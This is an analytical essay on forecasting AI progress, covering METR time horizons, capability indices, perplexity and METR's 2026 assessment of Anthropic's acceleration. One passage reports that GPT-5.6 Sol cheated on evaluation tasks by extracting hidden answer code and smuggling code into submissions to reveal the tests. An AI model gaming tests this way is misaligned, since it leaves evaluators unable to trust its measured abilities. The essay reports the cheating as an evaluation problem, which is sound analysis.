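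With so few hard tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently along its whole length, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% sooner.

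A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's horizon. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop reflects the noise in a horizon based on so few tasks. METR has also made at least one mistake. It left a term in its formula that flattened every curve, and correcting this in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Overall, Barry thinks that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula, and that reasonable formulas generally give results inside the published intervals.

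The intervals were inadequate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

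METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. This may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, so changing how cheating is scored shifted the estimate by the equivalent of more than 16 months of progress at the November rate.

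METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, so the horizon would not have shown whether GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead. METR instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models. That was sensible, but a forecaster can't treat the conclusion as fresh evidence that the trend is continuing, because METR used the trend to reach it.

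### Whether equal multiples are equally hard

The chart gives every doubling the same height, which treats going from 3 minutes to 30 as the same achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve to fit the data.

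The relationship between task length and difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so the jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. To check that the flat stretch was real, the researchers fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Their two models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, although most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the choice of model made almost no difference.

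Kwa had already said that a more flexible curve would be an improvement. METR had kept the simple curve because it wanted a method that was easy to understand and had too few tasks to fit a more complicated one. When Barry gave each AI its own flexible curve, the predictions did not improve. Nguyen and Fithian got around the shortage of tasks by using one curve for all 26 AIs.

Using METR's data, *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation. This is compatible with the results of Nguyen and Fithian, who also found that human time predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole. A line can fit well overall and still be wrong between 2 and 30 minutes, which is a small part of a range from about a second to more than 20 hours.

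Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the historical exponential growth. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling, so the chart seems to be a good record of how fast ability has grown. The conversion into human time is weaker, and extrapolating to a working month depends on it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than the present ones should follow the straight line. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon from a week to a month, but if difficulty rises steeply in that range, the same step could take much longer than two doublings normally would.

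### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Many of the problems with the horizon affect a forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every true horizon would be half the published one, but the slope of the trend would be the same. The month-long horizon would arrive one doubling later, which is 3.6 months on the fast trend and seven months on the slow one. In the earlier calculation, which started from a five-hour horizon, choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 moved the date by 17 months.

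*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. METR's overestimates of task length are probably largest for the tasks with the longest recorded times, and Barry thinks correcting for this might instead lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

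Kwa defends the original work on the same grounds. He says he can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. In his view, the important results were the slope and the rough date for a month-long horizon, and in January 2026 he thought METR had done well on both.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and has estimated times for the rest. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler worries that stronger contractors may have been timed on the harder tasks. Long tasks would then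 look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

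## Capability demonstrations and composite scores

As METR's tasks become too easy to measure the best models, forecasters rely more on other signals. These include demonstrations, which are single feats such as proving a famous conjecture, and composite scores, which combine many test results into one number. A demonstration can reveal an ability that no benchmark covers, but it is weak evidence of how often the AI could repeat the feat. Composite scores are steadier, but a ten-point rise is harder to interpret.

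### What one success establishes

A demonstration shows that an AI can do something at least once, but not how often it would succeed, how much the attempt cost, how much people helped or how many failures went unpublished. Suppose a company tries its AI on 300 open problems. If the AI has a 1% chance of solving each one, the company has a 95% chance of at least one success to announce. If the AI's chance is only 0.1%, the company still has a 26% chance. At least one success is therefore less than four times as likely with the better AI. Three or more successes would be about 160 times as likely, but a forecaster can only calculate this if they know how many problems the company tried.

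How much reliability matters depends on the task. An AI with a 10% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 attempts. That is good enough for discoveries such as finding a proof, which only has to happen once, if someone can easily pick out a success from the failures. A payroll has to be right every month, so it needs a much more reliable AI.

### The mathematical results of 2026

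In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a Lean 4 version of the proof for the more general form of the hypothesis. Lean 4 is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

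Machine checking removes doubt about whether the proofs are correct. For 3-SAT, there is also good evidence that the result didn't depend on one lucky run or on hidden human help. Anthropic published its own refutation, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. But a correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the models failed to solve.

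Both results should have greatly changed forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, especially those that assumed AI could not produce important new ideas. They should have changed forecasts of an Automated Coder (AC) much less, because software engineering depends more on doing many ordinary things reliably. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does need new ideas, so the results are some evidence for an earlier SAR. But an SAR also has to choose which ideas to test, and each test may require an expensive training run, whereas an AI mathematician can try thousands of proofs that fail with little expense beyond running the AI itself.

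The 3-SAT result is a little closer to AI research than the Riemann proof, because it is a faster algorithm, and better algorithms are one of the two sources of effective compute. However, the new algorithm is only guaranteed to be faster on sufficiently large problems, which may be far larger than anyone needs to solve. The two results also came within weeks of each other from the same generation of models, so they provide less evidence than two independent results would.

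Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects something similar in AI research itself. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports that he thinks a series of breakthroughs in basic training methods could begin as early as 2027. Like a proof, a better training method has to be found only once, but confirming that it works at full scale costs far more than checking a proof. Pachocki also said that OpenAI's progress in 2026 came mainly from long-running research and investment in compute, and that automation had played a small part so far.

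### Software that an AI can check for itself

Easy verification also explains a large error that Greenblatt found in his own forecasts. He had expected the 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on easily verified software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. In March 2026, he wrote for Redwood Research that the ratio seemed to be about 20, and that well over 100 was plausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at the time. A ratio of four would give 48 hours on the easily verified tasks, while a ratio of 20 gives 240 hours, or almost a month and a half of work. Greenblatt estimated a range of a month to several years for the best public models.

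Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps both in training and while the AI works, when it can write tests and keep improving its solution until it passes them. A bad decision then wastes some time but doesn't ruin the project. He believes this self-checking matters more than the benefit in training, and that models do far worse when they can't check their own work, even on tasks their developers can mark automatically.

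The figure of 20 is one researcher's estimate from a few projects, including his own and a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It also applies only to a 50% success rate. For the end of 2026, Greenblatt expected a horizon of years to decades on these tasks at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

He thought horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. By his estimates, horizons on easily verified software tasks are therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work, a gap of 5.3 to 5.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster who used horizons on easily verified software to predict those on ordinary company work would be 19 to 21 months too early.

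This calculation assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, and they probably don't. Greenblatt thinks growth on easily verified tasks is already faster than exponential, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on a task of almost any length. He saw much slower improvement in judgement. When he gave his agents a difficult AI research problem that people had already optimised well, they made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, because they were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

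Progress in one domain is a good signal for another only if the same obstacle limits both. Success on easily verified software is good evidence that AI will soon build research tools and write fast code for experiments that people have specified precisely. It is much weaker evidence that AI will soon choose experiments well, and models still did badly on METR's November tests of judgement. Greenblatt's March estimate left out tasks that need new ideas, but the autumn's proofs suggest that a lack of ideas is now less of an obstacle where a computer can check the answer.

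### Failures on easy questions

Models that prove famous conjectures still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without giving the models tools.

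The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right when given four tries at each of the four versions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

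If failures were independent across tries, a model with a 97% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models did better than that because their failures were concentrated in particular questions. A user would still struggle to avoid those questions because, for each of the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one version. A user could test three versions successfully and then get a wrong answer on the fourth.

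Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had already got it wrong. This selects for failures, just as a demonstration selects for successes, so the results do not show that the best models are unreliable on one in seven easy tasks in general. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. The study did not test whether people would be right 16 times out of 16.

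Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning barely helped with them. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The exam should therefore hardly change a forecast for an AC, which works mainly with text and can run tests. It is more relevant to forecasts of AI that can do all white-collar work, which includes reading charts and forms without anyone checking the results. Consistency is also improving quickly, with the strict score rising from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2.

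### Turning many benchmarks into one score

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many of them into a single scale on which models of different years can be compared. The method is item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, but here each benchmark takes the place of a single question. The standard formula is

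expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Models at 170 and 180 would both score above 99%, so telling them apart requires a harder benchmark. Results from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can then place a model on the same scale even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic uses an internal version, AECI, which adds the company's own benchmarks, and METR's November finding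 of faster progress is based partly on AECI.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone has to fix two points to set the scale, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, both without the uncertainty ranges given for other models. One point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

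If the best score rises along a straight line, the odds of success on any given benchmark grow by the same factor every year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, ten extra points multiply the odds by 7.4, which raises a model's success rate from 12% to 50%, or from 50% to 88%. Progress is constant only as the formula defines it. Equal rises in points need not bring equal gains in usefulness, and a different formula could turn the straight line into a curve.

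The estimated size of an acceleration in AI progress depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A forecaster can be fairly confident that progress became faster in 2024, but not that its rate nearly doubled.

One score can also hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have nearly the same ECI score (149.9 and 150), although METR initially estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about twice GPT-5's. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5's score runs from 146.6 to 152.6. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified ranges, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

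A single company can also change the slope of the trend line for the industry's best model. In late 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then took the lead. Anthropic's models kept their earlier rate of improvement until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, and combining the two changes would wrongly suggest a fourfold acceleration. Given the timing, Anthropic may have sped up simply because it got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

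### Perplexity as a yardstick

The ECI depends on which benchmarks exist and on someone writing harder ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before and does not depend on benchmarks. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of what it learned then. He wants AI companies to use perplexity, along with other measures, to agree on limits they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

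The usual form is the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored 0.986, GPT-4 scored 0.913, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model scored 0.732. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%.

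According to 自由時報, Pachocki saw important new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity once the figure fell below 0.8, and breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. He expects further advances between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Getting from Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

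A forecast of when AI will reach 0.70 doesn't include what it will be able to do then. Pachocki himself can't say which abilities will appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The thresholds at 0.8 and 0.76 are after-the-fact descriptions based on one company's models.

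A forecaster who watched only perplexity would also have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that perplexity barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2. Nearly all of that gain came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

This is the main objection in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he thinks it makes a poor basis for a limit. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models:

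| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own index, are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Epoch AI's public scores for the four models are all within about three points of their AECI scores.

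Kaplan's other two objections are that companies under a limit could change the figure by adjusting the training data or the test format, and that they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. These objections matter less for forecasting, since companies have little reason to distort a measure that isn't used to limit them.

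The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent fall in OpenAI's figure is partly an artefact, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured 19 openly available reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. Figures from different companies are not comparable, so outsiders can compare only how fast each one falls.

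Ivanov also estimated how much progress perplexity leaves out. His formula for predicting a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a forecaster who relies on perplexity alone will miss about half the progress. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

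## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. METR based its estimate of the pace partly on AECI scores, which it published as a graph. Because the evidence for AI's share was largely redacted by Anthropic, readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement on that figure.

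### Eleven weeks of access

Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. METR wanted to find out whether capabilities at Anthropic were growing faster than before and how much AI was contributing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

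*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not receive access to them. For those models, it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

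Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. Those dates are better than public release dates for measuring the pace of progress. A constant two-month delay before public release would shift the trend line without changing its slope. But if the delay grew from two months to five over a year, 12 months of internal progress would seem to take 15, and a trend based on release dates would understate the pace by a fifth.

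### How much faster the scores are rising

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's public index.

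The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the estimate. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Its alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence alone therefore leaves a serious possibility that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

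When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. For example, if the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, the later rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor guide to real progress, and the estimate of 1.9 would deserve more weight.

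METR's baseline may also be unusually slow, because Anthropic did not speed up with the rest of the industry in 2024. Some of the increase since late 2025 could be a one-time catch-up.

Another possibility is that Mythos was a one-time jump, after which progress returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz says the public models alone fit that explanation fairly well, but the unreleased ones don't. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model), to about 1.9. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a lasting acceleration, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos. These are one reader's fits to a few noisy points, but they suggest that a jump explains some but not most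 of the 1.9.

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Most but not all of the team agreed. The benchmark evidence alone could support anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the central figure of 2 must depend heavily on evidence that METR could not publish. The estimate is also weak evidence about open-ended work, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy to measure its best models well.

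### How much of the increase comes from AI

To estimate AI's share, METR considered what else could have sped up progress. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other causes unrelated to AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Its 80% estimate is subjective and substantially uncertain, and it applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year's progress.

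If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.8 times. With the same 80% share, it would be 1.24 times at an overall pace of 1.3 and 2.6 times at a pace of 3. The uncertainty about the pace therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether AI's share is 70% or 90%.

Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. A third researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR also found that AI was mainly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own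 to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life".

METR excluded training compute, but Anthropic may also have used more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company had a strong incentive to do so. If AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas to test, and each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable. Under Greenblatt's formula, if both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI labour and 36% to experiment compute.

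Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic could keep buying experiment compute, or moving it from other uses, at a constant cost, which is probably false when chips are scarce. But Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, reports that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute before AI labour's share reached 80%.

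Much of the disagreement is about how to divide the credit between AI and compute. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole effect, as METR may have done. But a forecast has to separate the contributions of labour and compute, because an acceleration from labour alone could continue through a chip shortage, while one that needs matching growth in experiment compute would slow down.

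METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and it expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments. One researcher it interviewed said that ideas and compute were now the only limits on their work. Both statements can be true if Anthropic can keep adding compute for experiments. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much compute METR thought Anthropic would need.

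### What readers cannot check

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the report lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

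Readers can still refit the AECI trend from the published graph, as dprkay did, but they can't check why METR settled on about 2 when several analyses gave less, how it arrived at 80%, or how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving. A direct measurement of algorithmic progress would be especially useful, because it would remove much of the guesswork about labour uplift.

Publishing everything might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially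 sensitive details.

The assessment had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. These disclosures help, but the potential conflicts of interest would matter less if outsiders could repeat the analysis.

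### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In her response, she calculates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. She arrives at very roughly tenfold in three steps.

She begins with the compute multipliers, which is Anthropic's name for improvements to algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, these have to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute:

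algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / s

Here s is the share of normal growth in effective compute that comes from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast if s is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if s is a half. These figures match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

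Cotra then squares this range to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9, because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and assumes experiment compute follows its old trend.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. At the old pace, hiring and chip purchases grew fast enough to make up for this, but at the new pace AI has to supply the difference. Several months later, the uplift that first doubled progress is no longer enough to sustain that pace. So Cotra raises her estimate to about 10, adding that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

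Most of that uncertainty comes from METR's estimate of the pace. The table below applies her first two steps to several overall speeds. It counts only the 80% of the extra speed that METR attributes to AI, uses values of s from a half to two-thirds, and leaves out diminishing returns.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic speed-up due to AI | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4–1.5 | 1.8–2.2 |
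| 1.4 times | 1.5–1.6 | 2.2–2.7 |
| 2 times | 2.2–2.6 | 4.8–6.8 |
| 3 times | 3.4–4.2 | 12–18 |

If the figure of 1.4 from all developers' models is right, AI has a little more than doubled the work of Anthropic's researchers, which would still be a large effect but far less than tenfold. The estimates of pace differ moderately, but the estimates of labour differ greatly because they come from squaring the speed-up.

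The calculation also depends on experiment compute staying on its old trend. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased it in proportion to labour, the squaring step is unnecessary and the middle column of the table gives the labour uplift. Doubling overall progress would then take an uplift of only 2.2 to 2.6. This may be the most serious challenge to Cotra's figure, and Anthropic's records of its compute use could resolve it.

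The required uplift depends less on the exponents than on how easily labour can replace compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 requires an uplift of 5.3 instead of 6.25. If both inputs have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is 2.58 (the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates), the same speed-up requires an uplift of about 4.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the speed-up would be impossible, because even unlimited labour could only double the pace of research. METR's finding is therefore evidence against the view that a shortage of compute should already have stopped the acceleration, though Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

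Diminishing returns could push the uplift well above 10. If algorithms normally become 2.5 times as efficient each year and then improve at 2.5 times that pace for six months, they end up about twice as efficient as they would have been on the old trend. In the research equation, φ determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If φ is 0.5, research effort has to rise by a further factor of 1.4 to keep up the new pace. That requires twice as much labour, which raises the uplift from 6.25 to 12.5. If φ is 0, it requires four times as much labour, and the uplift reaches 25. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore holds only if diminishing returns are fairly mild or the period of fast progress is shorter.

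### Comparing the calculation with what staff report

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra finds the number surprisingly close to her own figure of 10, but her method could also have produced 3 or 25 with reasonable inputs, so the match should not add much confidence.

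The two numbers may not measure the same thing. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave a strict definition. Under it, a fourfold uplift means that AI is as valuable to the company as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, without AI. An employee who voted for 12 might have been thinking only of programming. They might also have counted experiments they would not have run without AI, which are worth less on average than the ones they would have chosen anyway. Either would make the polls overstate the uplift in Cotra's sense.

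A controlled experiment would be better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

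This figure compares two AI models with each other rather than with unaided work, so it doesn't contradict the polls. It also covers only one task, with a clear measure of success, and both models may be worse than the ones Anthropic's staff were using in October. But random assignment avoids relying on people's estimates of their own productivity, which earlier METR research found to be poor. Adding a group that works without AI, and tasks that involve choosing what to investigate, would produce a measurement much closer to the uplift Cotra is trying to calculate.

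### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's scaling policy, its commitments for handling increasingly capable models, defines dramatic acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

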